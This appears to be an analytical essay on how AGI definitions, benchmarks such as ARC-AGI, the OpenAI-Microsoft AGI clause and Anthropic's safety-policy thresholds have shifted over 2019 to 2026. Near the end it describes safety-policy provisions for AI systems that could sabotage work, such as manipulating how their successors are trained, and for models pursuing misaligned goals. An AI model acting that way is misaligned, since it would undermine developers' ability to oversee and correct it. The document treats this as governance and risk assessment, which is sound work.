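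In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable qualities of trees, then rated how essential various attributes were to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than the tree group did. Santoro and Monin ran further experiments to check whether people were merely saying what the researchers wanted to hear, or whether thinking about any humanlike thing would have the same effect. They found that simply mentioning AI advances was enough to produce the shift. The five studies had 5,111 participants in total.

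The experiments only half support the idea that people protect human distinctiveness by moving the goalposts. As Santoro and Monin acknowledge, participants didn't rate shared attributes such as logic as any less essential to being human after reading that machines were good at them. Tesler's remark predicts that they would, and so did the researchers. The participants were also rating what is essential to being human, which is different from what counts as intelligence. A person could decide that love matters more than she had thought and still agree that a chess program is intelligent. With around 400 people in each group, an experiment can also detect quite a small shift.

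*Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness* (Cha, Baek and colleagues, 2020) reported a similar pattern in earlier studies. It began with an AI's defeat of a human Go champion, which people saw as a threat to human rationality. In three studies, participants prompted to compare humans with machines were more likely than a control group to see attributes such as emotional responsiveness as uniquely human or as superior to what machines have. In a fourth, people who felt that humans had lost their distinctiveness in rationality put more value on the other attributes. Psychologists have also found, in experiments with 920 people, that participants rated agency, roughly the capacity to act on one's own, as less essential to humanity when robots seemed to have a lot of it.

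Other studies link exposure to AI with seeing humans as less special. In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (2024), people rated the ability to act and the ability to feel as less uniquely human after seeing a language model's responses. In *Exploring Associations Among AI Usage, Anthropomorphism, and Perceived Human Uniqueness in Adolescents*, Pan, Xu and Ward surveyed 487 people aged 13 to 19 in late 2024. Participants rated the capacity of humans and AI to plan and to feel from 0 to 10, and the gap between the ratings measured perceived human uniqueness. For each extra point on a five-point scale of AI use, the gap was 0.61 points smaller for planning and 0.79 smaller for feeling, mainly because heavier users rated AI higher. The survey doesn't show whether using AI changes people's views or people with those views use AI more.

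*AI-induced dehumanization* may help explain why the studies disagree. When an AI system has social and emotional abilities, people attribute a humanlike mind to it, and their view of other people moves towards their lower view of the machine. When its abilities are unlike those of humans, they contrast people with it instead. Santoro and Monin's participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT became widely known, when machines probably seemed more alien. Santoro and Monin wonder whether people who use AI tools every day still feel threatened. If they don't, the wish to protect human distinctiveness would explain less of the reaction to GPT-4.5 than of the reaction to Deep Blue.

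None of these experiments follows people who had committed to a test of intelligence before a machine passed it. The experiments make it plausible that wanting to feel special affects what some people say about AI, but they can't show that it led researchers to abandon chess or the Turing test as measures of intelligence.

### ARC-AGI: replacing the test on purpose

The ARC-AGI series is a harder case, because its makers release a new version around the time machines start to do well on the old one. The computer scientist François Chollet introduced the first version in 2019 and defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows, how much practice it gets and how unfamiliar the tasks are. By this definition, a system can be very good at chess without being very intelligent if it needed a lot of built-in knowledge or practice. In ARC-AGI-1, the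 test-taker therefore sees a few examples of coloured grids that follow an unstated rule and has to apply the rule to a new grid. People found this easy, but the best AI systems of the time scored around 5%.

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored between 76% and 88% on the first version of ARC-AGI, depending on how much computing power it used. ARC-AGI-2 came out the following March. Chollet and his colleagues had planned the new version before o3's result, although the timing could suggest that they raised the bar because a machine had cleared it. In a technical report earlier that December, when the best entry in their competition stood at about 55%, they had said that a second version was on its way and that the first had flaws, including that simple brute-force search could solve many of its tasks. When the o3 result came out, Chollet also predicted that o3 might score under 30% on the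 new version. The model that OpenAI released under that name in April 2025 scored about 3%.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small interactive games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. A preview came out in July 2025, when the best model scored about 16% on ARC-AGI-2, and the full version followed in March 2026, when the leading models were approaching human level on ARC-AGI-2.

| Version | What it adds | Best AI scores before replacement | When the makers announced a successor |
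|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | inferring a rule from a few examples | 76% to 88% | before the o3 result, with the best competition entry at about 55% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | interpreting symbols, combining several rules | approaching human level | by July 2025, with the best model at about 16% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | exploring, setting goals, planning | 62.7% or 99.9% so far | still the current version in September 2026 |

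So the makers announced each replacement before AI systems had come close to saturating the previous version. They also never said that a high score on any version would amount to AGI. Chollet says AGI will have arrived when people can no longer come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI.

*Summits and Goalposts*, a blog post by gus1365199, defends the ARC-AGI series with a distinction from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. When the orbit of Uranus didn't fit Newton's theory, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, worked out where it should be, and found Neptune there. Ptolemaic astronomers kept adding circles to their model, which accounted for past observations but predicted nothing new. On this view, the makers of ARC-AGI resemble the astronomers who found Neptune, because each version commits them in advance to a description of what AI still lacks. Commentators who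 respond to each success by listing something else machines can't do resemble the Ptolemaic astronomers.

The comparison with Neptune seems a little generous. Chollet and his colleagues look for tasks that people can do and current models can't, so a low score at release is partly a result of how they choose the tasks. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best model scored about 0.5%, although humans could solve every game. This does show that such tasks still existed. But the score was low because the test had become much harder, and a reader who saw only the 0.5% might think that AI had made no progress since 2019. The prediction about o3 is better evidence for the defence, because o3 already existed and could have done well.

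Scores have since risen well above 0.5%. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the series, reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. In September, it published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects the model to the games, and 99.9% with a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for managing what the model keeps in its context. OpenAI says that Astra saturates the test. ARC Prize treats the 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, and says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

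Chollet's definition doesn't settle which score matters, because it is based on how efficiently a system learns given what it started with, and OpenAI's features could be seen as part of the system or as extra help from its engineers. If they are general features that would help with almost any long task, it seems fair to count them. If OpenAI tuned them to games like these, then the 99.9% partly measures the engineers, as Hernández-Orallo suspected of Deep Blue. Anyone who later claims that a fourth version moved the goalposts would first have to decide which of the two scores had cleared the third version.

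### The argument in *Nature*

Some researchers think the search for harder tests has gone on long enough. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue mainly that "by reasonable standards" we already have generally intelligent artificial systems, once we make fair comparisons and avoid a bias towards humans (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

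Chen and colleagues propose no single decisive test. According to Johnson, who summarised the comment for the University of California, they set out three tiers of increasingly demanding evidence, as we might when judging a person:

- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation
- expert level: gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning
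- superhuman level: revolutionary scientific breakthroughs

Chen and colleagues think that the leading language models have reached the first two tiers. The third can't be a requirement for general intelligence, since few humans would meet it. They also describe the AI effect as bad science. They think hypotheses that "retreat before each new success", always predicting failure just beyond what machines can do, reflect a dogmatic commitment to scepticism. The objection is fair against a critic who keeps predicting failure and never changes her theory when proved wrong, but it is much weaker against someone who, like Chollet, said beforehand that one test wouldn't be enough.

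Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of claims about AI progress, argues in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on benchmarks does not entail general intelligence. He says definitions that rely on benchmarks miss the generality that was central to the original idea of AGI. If he is right, Chen and colleagues are the ones who moved the goalposts, by making the standard for AGI easier to meet.

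There is some reason to worry about this, because Chen and colleagues published their tiers when models could already meet two of them. They can reply that they ask of machines only what we ask of people. Nobody makes a colleague demonstrate every human ability before accepting that she has general intelligence. But we can usually assume that a person who wins an olympiad medal can also learn an unfamiliar game or notice an obvious mistake in her own work, because human abilities tend to occur together. Whether they also do so in language models is an empirical question, and much of the disagreement between Chen and Marcus depends on the answer.

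## AGI definitions with money or reputation attached

The dispute between Chen and Marcus is mostly about evidence. But for several years, a lot of money depended on when OpenAI reached AGI, because its contract with Microsoft included the term. OpenAI stood to gain if AGI was declared early, while Microsoft would benefit from a delay.

### The charter and the first Microsoft deal

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It is hard to tell whether a system meets this definition without deploying it, and laws or ethical concerns may slow deployment regardless of what the system can do. The economic value of many jobs is also hard to define, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*.

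At first, only a promise by OpenAI depended on the definition of AGI. OpenAI committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A stricter definition of AGI could therefore let OpenAI keep competing for longer. But OpenAI would also judge whether a rival was close enough and careful enough, so the promise never constrained it much.

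The meaning of "AGI" began to matter financially in July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI announced that it intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Under this arrangement, OpenAI could keep its best technology from one of its biggest investors by declaring AGI early. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare AGI too early (Fortune, 2025).

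OpenAI has also defined AGI more broadly, in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The same systems can meet one definition but not the other. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Marcus imagines developers automating every job one at a time, with a separate specialised system for each. Together the systems would outperform humans at most paid work, but none would be generally intelligent.

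OpenAI's charter is five years older than the broader definition, which Marcus dates to February 2023. He wrongly presents the charter's wording as a later retreat from that definition. OpenAI's fault was having two definitions at once rather than replacing one with the other.

### The $100 billion test

In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 on a financial test for AGI. According to documents that OpenAI gave investors, it would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Deep View, citing the same report, wrote that Microsoft's share was $93 billion and that OpenAI's board kept the decision to declare AGI.

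The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes a test with two conditions. The systems must outperform humans at most commercially valuable work, which is much like the charter's condition, and they must also make the profits. Marcus called the test absurd because the iPhone achieved AGI long ago by a pure profit definition. He would be right if profit were sufficient, but the iPhone fails the first condition.

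The profit condition is odd even as an addition, because whether a system meets it depends partly on the company's competition. If two companies built identical systems, but one had no competitors and the other had ten, the first system might be able to earn $100 billion and the second might not, so only the first would be AGI.

The test makes more sense as a commercial term. It protected Microsoft, which would keep its access at least until OpenAI had technology that could earn enough to pay it back in full. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. But its systems only had to be *able* to generate the profits, so the board could have declared AGI based on a forecast.

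The two companies disagreed about how near AGI was. OpenAI executives, including chief executive Sam Altman, believed they were close to being able to declare it, according to the press report summarised in OODA Loop's *OpenAI Microsoft rift hinges on how smart AI can get*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach AGI, and his company was pushing to remove the clause. Each company's view suited its interests, which doesn't show that either was insincere but was a reason not to let either one decide alone.

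### The expert panel, and what replaced it

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft signed a new agreement that requires an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft was in a strong position to ask for this because OpenAI needed its approval to restructure as a for-profit company, and could have lost as much as $10 billion if it had not done so by the end of the year (*OpenAI has an AGI problem*).

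They amended the agreement again on 27 April 2026. The table compares the terms Microsoft described in October 2025 with those it described in April (Microsoft, 2026).

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | until the panel verifies AGI | through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | through 2032, including models built after AGI | through 2032, no longer exclusive |
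| Exclusive sale of OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud | until AGI | ended |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | not mentioned |
| Who decides whether OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI declares it and the panel verifies it | not mentioned |

Under the October terms, OpenAI still had a strong reason to want a low bar for AGI. It paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, so every $10 billion it earned before the panel's verdict would cost it $2 billion. Microsoft also had one reason to want an early declaration, because its models would be subject to limits on computing power if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before then. But it gained far more from a high bar.

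The panel changed who would judge the claim, but the October announcement did not state the standard the experts would apply. Three weeks later, Scientific American asked how they would decide. The panel would also have had to pick a single moment when AGI was reached, although OpenAI had described the first AGI as just one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, as The Decoder pointed out.

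On 27 February 2026 the two companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. Two months later they agreed on the April terms. Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause was dead. Aguilera Briones (2026) is more cautious in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, because the companies have not said why they changed the terms or whether the panel keeps any function. The panel could still matter for Microsoft's rights to research methods, for example.

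The revenue share no longer gives either company a reason to prefer a high or a low bar for AGI. In return, OpenAI can sell its models through rival cloud companies, and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of what it earns from reselling them (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026)). The companies first changed who would judge whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and then removed most of the consequences of reaching it, without publicly changing the definition.

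### Altman on whether the term is useful

Altman had lost some enthusiasm for the term AGI. In the summer of 2025 he told CNBC that it was "not a super-useful term", according to a Fortune report cited by the blog enlightenedspectator. His criticism was reasonable, given that OpenAI had published two definitions and reportedly agreed on a third in private. But OpenAI's contract with Microsoft still depended on the term when he said this.

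A company that has made promises about AGI can also benefit from dropping the word, because outsiders then find it harder to say when the company must keep them. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, published the day before the April amendment, still gives OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity but no longer defines AGI. In *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), heise online saw a shift of emphasis from future AGI towards present-day concerns.

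The 2026 principles also have no equivalent of the charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project. In the closest passage, OpenAI expects that it will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" before going further. Altman promises in the same document to be transparent about when, how and why the company's operating principles change, but he doesn't say whether the charter's promise still holds.

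### "AGI has arrived"

On 6 September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" about OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors, with 400,000 more to come, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6* (Revell, 2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thought, a little more cautiously, that in a few years people would look back on Astra as the start of the AGI era (UNIAN, *Глава Nvidia заявив, що людство увійшло в епоху AGI*).

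Both men had an interest in the claim. Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $96 billion, $89 billion of it from data centres, and excitement about AGI helps it sell processors. Huang had already declared AGI's arrival once that year, citing the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. If AGI had arrived by then, it's unclear what Astra added. Brockman's interest was mostly in OpenAI's reputation, because the company's payments to Microsoft had stopped depending on AGI in April.

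Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", and accused him of trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". This criticism seems right whatever one thinks of Astra. Huang didn't name a published definition and argue that Astra met it, so nobody could test his claim.

Two analysts at the consultancy Forrester then accused Marcus of moving the goalposts himself. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, they say he helped develop the definition in *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, but then shifted the debate to ten requirements from a bet. Several of those requirements look to them more like superintelligence.

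### The ten-domain definition

Hendrycks and his colleagues define AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities, which psychologists developed from decades of testing people. They adapt human tests to machines and divide cognition into ten domains: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed.

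The 2025 paper "A Definition of AGI" scores models on ten domains, each worth 10% of the total, and a score of 100% would mean AGI. It scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. Models did well in areas that depend on knowledge and very badly at storing new long-term memories.

The choice to weight the domains equally affects the score a good deal. A system that was perfect in nine domains but couldn't store memories would score 90%, which sounds close to AGI. If memory storage were worth 30% of the total and the other nine domains shared the rest, the same system would score 70%. One could defend the heavier weight, since a worker who forgot everything overnight would struggle in most jobs. Only the requirement of 100% is unaffected by the weights, because meeting it takes full proficiency in every domain.

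### Did Marcus move?

Marcus insists in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief* that others have moved their goalposts but he has not. In May 2023 he defined AGI as flexible, general intelligence with "resourcefulness and reliability" at least "comparable" to those of humans. Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, who helped coin the term AGI, approved the definition at the time.

Around the same time, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis proposed concrete tests for a bet that Marcus offered Elon Musk. The tests included:

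- watching a film and explaining accurately what is going on, including the characters' motives and plot twists
- doing the same with a novel
- working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
- converting arbitrary mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can verify

Forrester is right that Marcus's bets can require more than ordinary human ability, but they already did in 2023, three years before Astra. Most people can follow a film, and many can cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, but very few could formalise an arbitrary proof. Marcus himself placed that task at the upper end of the list.

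Marcus's tests have changed, though. The ten-domain definition requires no cooking or other physical skill, so in that respect it is easier than the bet offered to Musk. It is probably harder in others, such as requiring full proficiency in auditory processing. Forrester doesn't date the ten-item bet. If Marcus drew up the ten items before he worked on the ten-domain definition, he can't have retreated to them from it.

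Marcus has not changed his wording, but it is vague enough to allow different standards. "Comparable" reliability could mean making as many mistakes as an average person, or as few as a careful professional. Marcus could therefore reject a system that met only the lower standard without changing his definition. His position would be stronger if he named one list of tests, said how many a system must pass, and kept to it.

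Forrester published its own criteria for AGI in August 2025. It defines AGI as software that can act autonomously towards goals across domains by learning skills, collaborating and building tools. But to reach the first of Forrester's four stages, "competent AGI", a system only has to act effectively within a specific domain, under close supervision. The other requirements include carrying out related tasks over several days, noticing gaps in its own knowledge, and refining its actions through memory and self-critique. These are demanding, but a system could apparently meet them in a single field, so it is hard to see why it would count as general.

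The analysts also grade generously. They count Astra as learning for itself because it refined its actions during the ARC-AGI games, although what it learned was lost at the end of each run and it needed software from OpenAI to manage its memory. They call collaboration the "thin leg". Forrester sells advice on what to do about AGI, and the post ends by inviting clients to book a session, so Forrester too benefits from a definition that is easy to meet.

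### One claim, several verdicts

Aguilera Briones, a postdoctoral researcher in business administration, judged a single claim by rival families of AGI definitions to show how much the choice of definition matters. The claim is that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It is his own reconstruction of a common argument, and he doesn't attribute it to anyone in particular. He grouped the definitions by what each one counts as an achievement.

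| Family | What it counts | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | results on a set of tasks | yes, if the tasks are broad enough and the systems really do better |
| Economic (OpenAI's charter) | paid work that AI could take over | undecided without evidence that AI can replace workers broadly |
| Capability levels (Levels of AGI) | position on a scale | no, the systems are only Emerging |
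| Psychometric (*A Definition of AGI*) | profile across human cognitive abilities | no, because of poor long-term memory |
| Skill acquisition (ARC-AGI) | efficiency at learning unfamiliar tasks | no, the best 2025 competition entry scored 24% on the second version |
| Deflationary | nothing, since it rejects a single threshold | declines to answer |

The phrase "a well-educated adult" makes the claim sound stronger than it is. Psychometric definitions require a system to match such an adult across the whole range of abilities, but under this claim systems only have to outperform one on *many* tasks, which the claimant can choose. A system with no long-term memory could easily meet the claim's standard but never the psychometric one.

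A defender of the claim can reply that the strict families of definitions set the wrong requirements, because a system that does most of what an educated adult is paid to do shouldn't also need the adult's memory. Aguilera Briones doesn't try to refute this. He treats it as an argument about which definition should have authority, and wants people who make it to do so openly and disclose what they stand to gain.

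His evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, and at least one of the verdicts now needs rechecking. Leading models have since come close to human level on the version of ARC-AGI where he recorded 24%. This largely removes the reason he gave for the "no", but it doesn't justify a "yes", because the makers of ARC-AGI never treated a high score as sufficient for AGI.

For each definition, he also asks who wrote it, what they stand to gain from how it is applied, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can verify or appeal that decision, and who may revise the definition. Some of his answers are below.

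| Definition | Who wrote it | Who certifies a result | Who may revise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | OpenAI | nobody in particular | OpenAI, by an undisclosed procedure |
| Levels of AGI | Google DeepMind researchers and co-authors | nobody beyond the authors' own ratings | no disclosed procedure |
| *A Definition of AGI* | a group from many institutions, some of them AI companies | the authors, with their own tests | the authors, except for the underlying theory |
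| ARC-AGI | the benchmark's makers, who run a non-profit prize | the prize programme, through open competition | the makers, in public numbered versions |

According to Aguilera Briones's audit, OpenAI would benefit if AGI, as its charter defines it, arrived early, because that would help it raise money, but also if it arrived later, because that would reduce its exposure to regulation. He doesn't infer from this that OpenAI chose the wording strategically. He rates the clarity and stability of each definition separately from the audit, because having a stake in a definition doesn't determine how well someone writes it.

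The main weakness of the study is that Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, grouped them, wrote the claim and scored the results himself. He acknowledges this and calls the study a demonstration, not a validation. He also discloses that he would benefit professionally if institutions adopted his ideas.

The problem is most serious for the performance family, the only one that can be used to certify the claim. Four of the other five families are represented by a published definition or benchmark, but he wrote the performance definition himself, as a composite. He then rated it low on four of his five criteria, partly because it doesn't specify the tasks or which humans to compare with. Someone who advocates a performance definition might have specified both. The obvious next step would be to give his scoring rules to several people who disagree about AGI and see whether they reach the same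 ratings.

### Would more evidence settle it?

Aguilera Briones draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who argued in the 1950s that some concepts are *essentially contested*, meaning that competent users disagree endlessly about how to apply them even when no one is confused. Democracy is a typical example. Two people might agree on every fact about a country's elections and courts but disagree about whether it is truly democratic, because one cares more about majority rule and the other about protecting minorities. Neither wants to give up the word, because calling a country democratic also praises it.

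AGI has several of the features Gallie described. Calling a system generally intelligent is partly praise. Intelligence has many components that people can weigh differently, and new cases can change how they apply the word. People who use rival definitions know that others use the term differently. Gallie also required that they recognise a common exemplar, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether they do. Human intelligence seems a reasonable candidate because everyone in the dispute agrees that people have general intelligence, although they disagree about which of its features a machine must share.

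If AGI is essentially contested, more evidence about what systems can do won't be enough to settle whether AGI has arrived. For instance, we could learn whether Astra meets the ten-domain definition by measuring its memory better, but that wouldn't settle whether memory should count for a tenth of general intelligence. Aguilera Briones claims only that we can't assume evidence will end the disagreement.

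However, the idea is easy to take too far. No one thinks a pocket calculator is AGI, and people would have little to argue about if a system met every definition in his table. The choice of definition matters for systems that meet some definitions but not others. As systems improve, they may meet more of the definitions, and the dispute could fade without anyone agreeing on what AGI means. If that happened within a few years, it would be some evidence that AGI was never essentially contested in Gallie's sense. Some of the disagreements, like the one between Chen and Marcus, are also largely empirical.

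Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that disagreement over the definition reflects real conflicts over what people value, which a single definition would hide. They want researchers to pursue several specific goals instead. They cite earlier work on privacy, another essentially contested concept, where the lack of agreement is considered useful because it lets the concept adapt to new technology. That flexibility may suit a research field, but it is much less useful to OpenAI and Microsoft, which needed to know when a payment would stop and ended up choosing a calendar year.

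## How safety thresholds have been rewritten, 2023 to 2026

A developer can change its own safety framework without another company's agreement, whereas OpenAI and Microsoft had to agree with each other to change what AGI meant for their contract. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the safety policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic has published nine versions of the policy since September 2023, five of them between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

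Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for automated AI research more often than any of its other thresholds. It is meant to identify the point at which AI systems do so much of the work of improving AI that progress speeds up sharply. Nobody has seen this happen, so that point is hard to define in advance.

### From a fixed test to a judgement

The first version of the policy had no threshold for AI research. The closest was a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. According to *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of company policies with government guidance by the think tank IAPS, a model reached this threshold if it passed at least half of a list of tasks, and a 10% success rate on a task counted as a pass. With ten tasks, a model could therefore reach the threshold by succeeding 10% of the time on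 five tasks and never on the others, an average success rate of 5%. IAPS objected that it is difficult to say how much risk to society such a threshold represents.

Version 2.0, in October 2024, turned this threshold into a "checkpoint". Reaching the threshold had automatically triggered stronger safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), but reaching the checkpoint led only to more testing and faster preparation. This is drift in the consequence of reaching the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which contains a changelog for every version, explains that the company had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and had come to believe that capabilities at that level did not call for ASL-3.

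The same revision no longer required Anthropic to use tests specified in advance. Instead, the company would have to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. Anthropic argued that fixed tests may miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warrants, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Both points are reasonable, but the change left outsiders without a number they could check.

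Anthropic also disclosed that it had broken some of its old rules, and version 2.0 relaxed two of them. It had finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and the new version extended the interval to six months. In one domain, its evaluations were not designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer the old policy called for, and the new version replaced that figure with informal estimates. Anthropic said that the rushed schedule had made the evaluations worse, that nobody could yet estimate such a buffer with confidence, and that the lapses posed minimal risk.

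### Two levels of automated research

Version 2.0 introduced the research threshold. A model would meet it by either fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic or causing "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Five months later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) split these criteria into two thresholds, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5, without changing the criteria themselves, and changed the consequences of meeting them.

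| Capability | Consequence in October 2024 | Consequence in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Automating an entry-level researcher's work (AI R&D-4) | at least ASL-3 security, with protection against states expected; an affirmative case expected | ASL-3 security; an affirmative case required |
| Dramatic acceleration (AI R&D-5) | at least ASL-3 security, with protection against states "especially" expected; an affirmative case expected | at least ASL-4 security, which protects against states; an affirmative case expected |

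The affirmative case in this table is separate from the case that a model is far from a threshold. In it, Anthropic would have to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals, meaning goals their developers did not intend, and explain how it had reduced those risks to acceptable levels. With the split, the March version made the affirmative case a firm duty at the lower level but dropped the expectation of protection against state attackers there.

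"Dramatic acceleration" had a numerical definition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) measures progress in *effective compute*, which treats every improvement in a model as if it came from using more computing power in training. A model has ten times the effective compute of an older one if it performs as well as the older one would have with ten times the training. Anthropic estimated the average yearly growth from early 2018 to early 2024 by multiplying three factors:

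- 4.2 for growth in the computing power used to train leading models
- 2.8 for more efficient algorithms
- 3 for improvements made after the main training run, which was an informal estimate

Multiplying these factors gives average growth of about 35 times a year. A model would cross the threshold if Anthropic observed or projected two years of this growth in a single year. Two years of growth is 35², or 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. The result is sensitive to the weakest part of the estimate, the factor of 3 for improvements after training. If that factor had been 2, average growth would have been about 24 times a year, and the threshold would have been about 550.

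### February 2026: the lower level disappears

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic could rule out both research thresholds by showing that a model could not yet do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. METR's time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 isn't directly comparable with this checkpoint, but it suggests that the model could no longer be ruled out this way. Without this easier test, someone had to judge whether the model could do everything an entry-level researcher does.

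Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was sufficiently below it. For the AI R&D-4 threshold, that would have meant writing the affirmative case. Anthropic had already decided not to rely on its judgement alone. When it released Opus 4.5, it promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on the day it announced the model.

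Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the threshold that Anthropic had been finding hard to rule out, which was the ability to automate the work of an entry-level researcher. The new policy has a single research threshold, which a model meets if it "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This is close to the old AI R&D-5 threshold.

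Anthropic also dropped its duty to write an affirmative case explaining how it had reduced the risk to acceptable levels, although some of the content survives. Version 3.0 added a threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly commit sabotage, such as by manipulating how their successors are trained. This threshold requires only "moderate capacity" for acting autonomously, so a model may well reach it before it could replace a researcher. Anthropic plans to describe the risk from such systems in regular Risk Reports. It also recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its systems will not commit sabotage with catastrophic effects. Anthropic expects to be able to meet this standard itself but does not guarantee that it will.

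Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite would reinforce what had worked, improve what had not, and make its decisions more transparent. The rewrite also dropped an earlier promise, described in GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, to pause development if adequate safeguards were not ready. The policy also explains why it separates the company's own plans from its recommendations to the industry. If one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. These reasons concern what a company should do once a model is dangerous, so they were compatible with keeping the lower research threshold and attaching a weaker consequence to it.

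The change didn't alter the verdict on Opus 4.6, which was below the old threshold and therefore below the much higher new one, but it matters for later models. Suppose a model can do everything an entry-level researcher does, but overall progress speeds up by only half because experiments still take weeks to run. That model would have crossed AI R&D-4 under the old wording, and Anthropic would have had to write an affirmative case, but it crosses no research threshold under version 3.0. The policy texts don't show whether any of Anthropic's models since February fits this description.

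### April 2026: what has to double

Readers soon found the new wording ambiguous. "Compress two years of progress into one" could mean that AI capabilities improve twice as fast, or that researchers become twice as productive. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, specifies the first meaning.

The choice of reading matters a lot if research depends on things besides researchers, such as computing power for experiments. Suppose the pace of progress grows with the square root of research effort. Doubling everyone's productivity would then increase the pace by only about 41%, and doubling the pace would require four times the productivity. A model that met the threshold on the productivity reading could be far below it on the capabilities reading.

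Anthropic described this as a clarification, and the older text supports that description. Version 2.2 already defined AI R&D-5 by growth in effective compute, not productivity, so someone who read version 3.0 with that definition in mind would have chosen the same meaning.

Anthropic gave an example to clarify what doubling the rate of progress means. Suppose that in a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 9-fold (3 × 3). Doubling the rate means achieving two normal years of growth in one, so the threshold would be 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in a year, not 18-fold.

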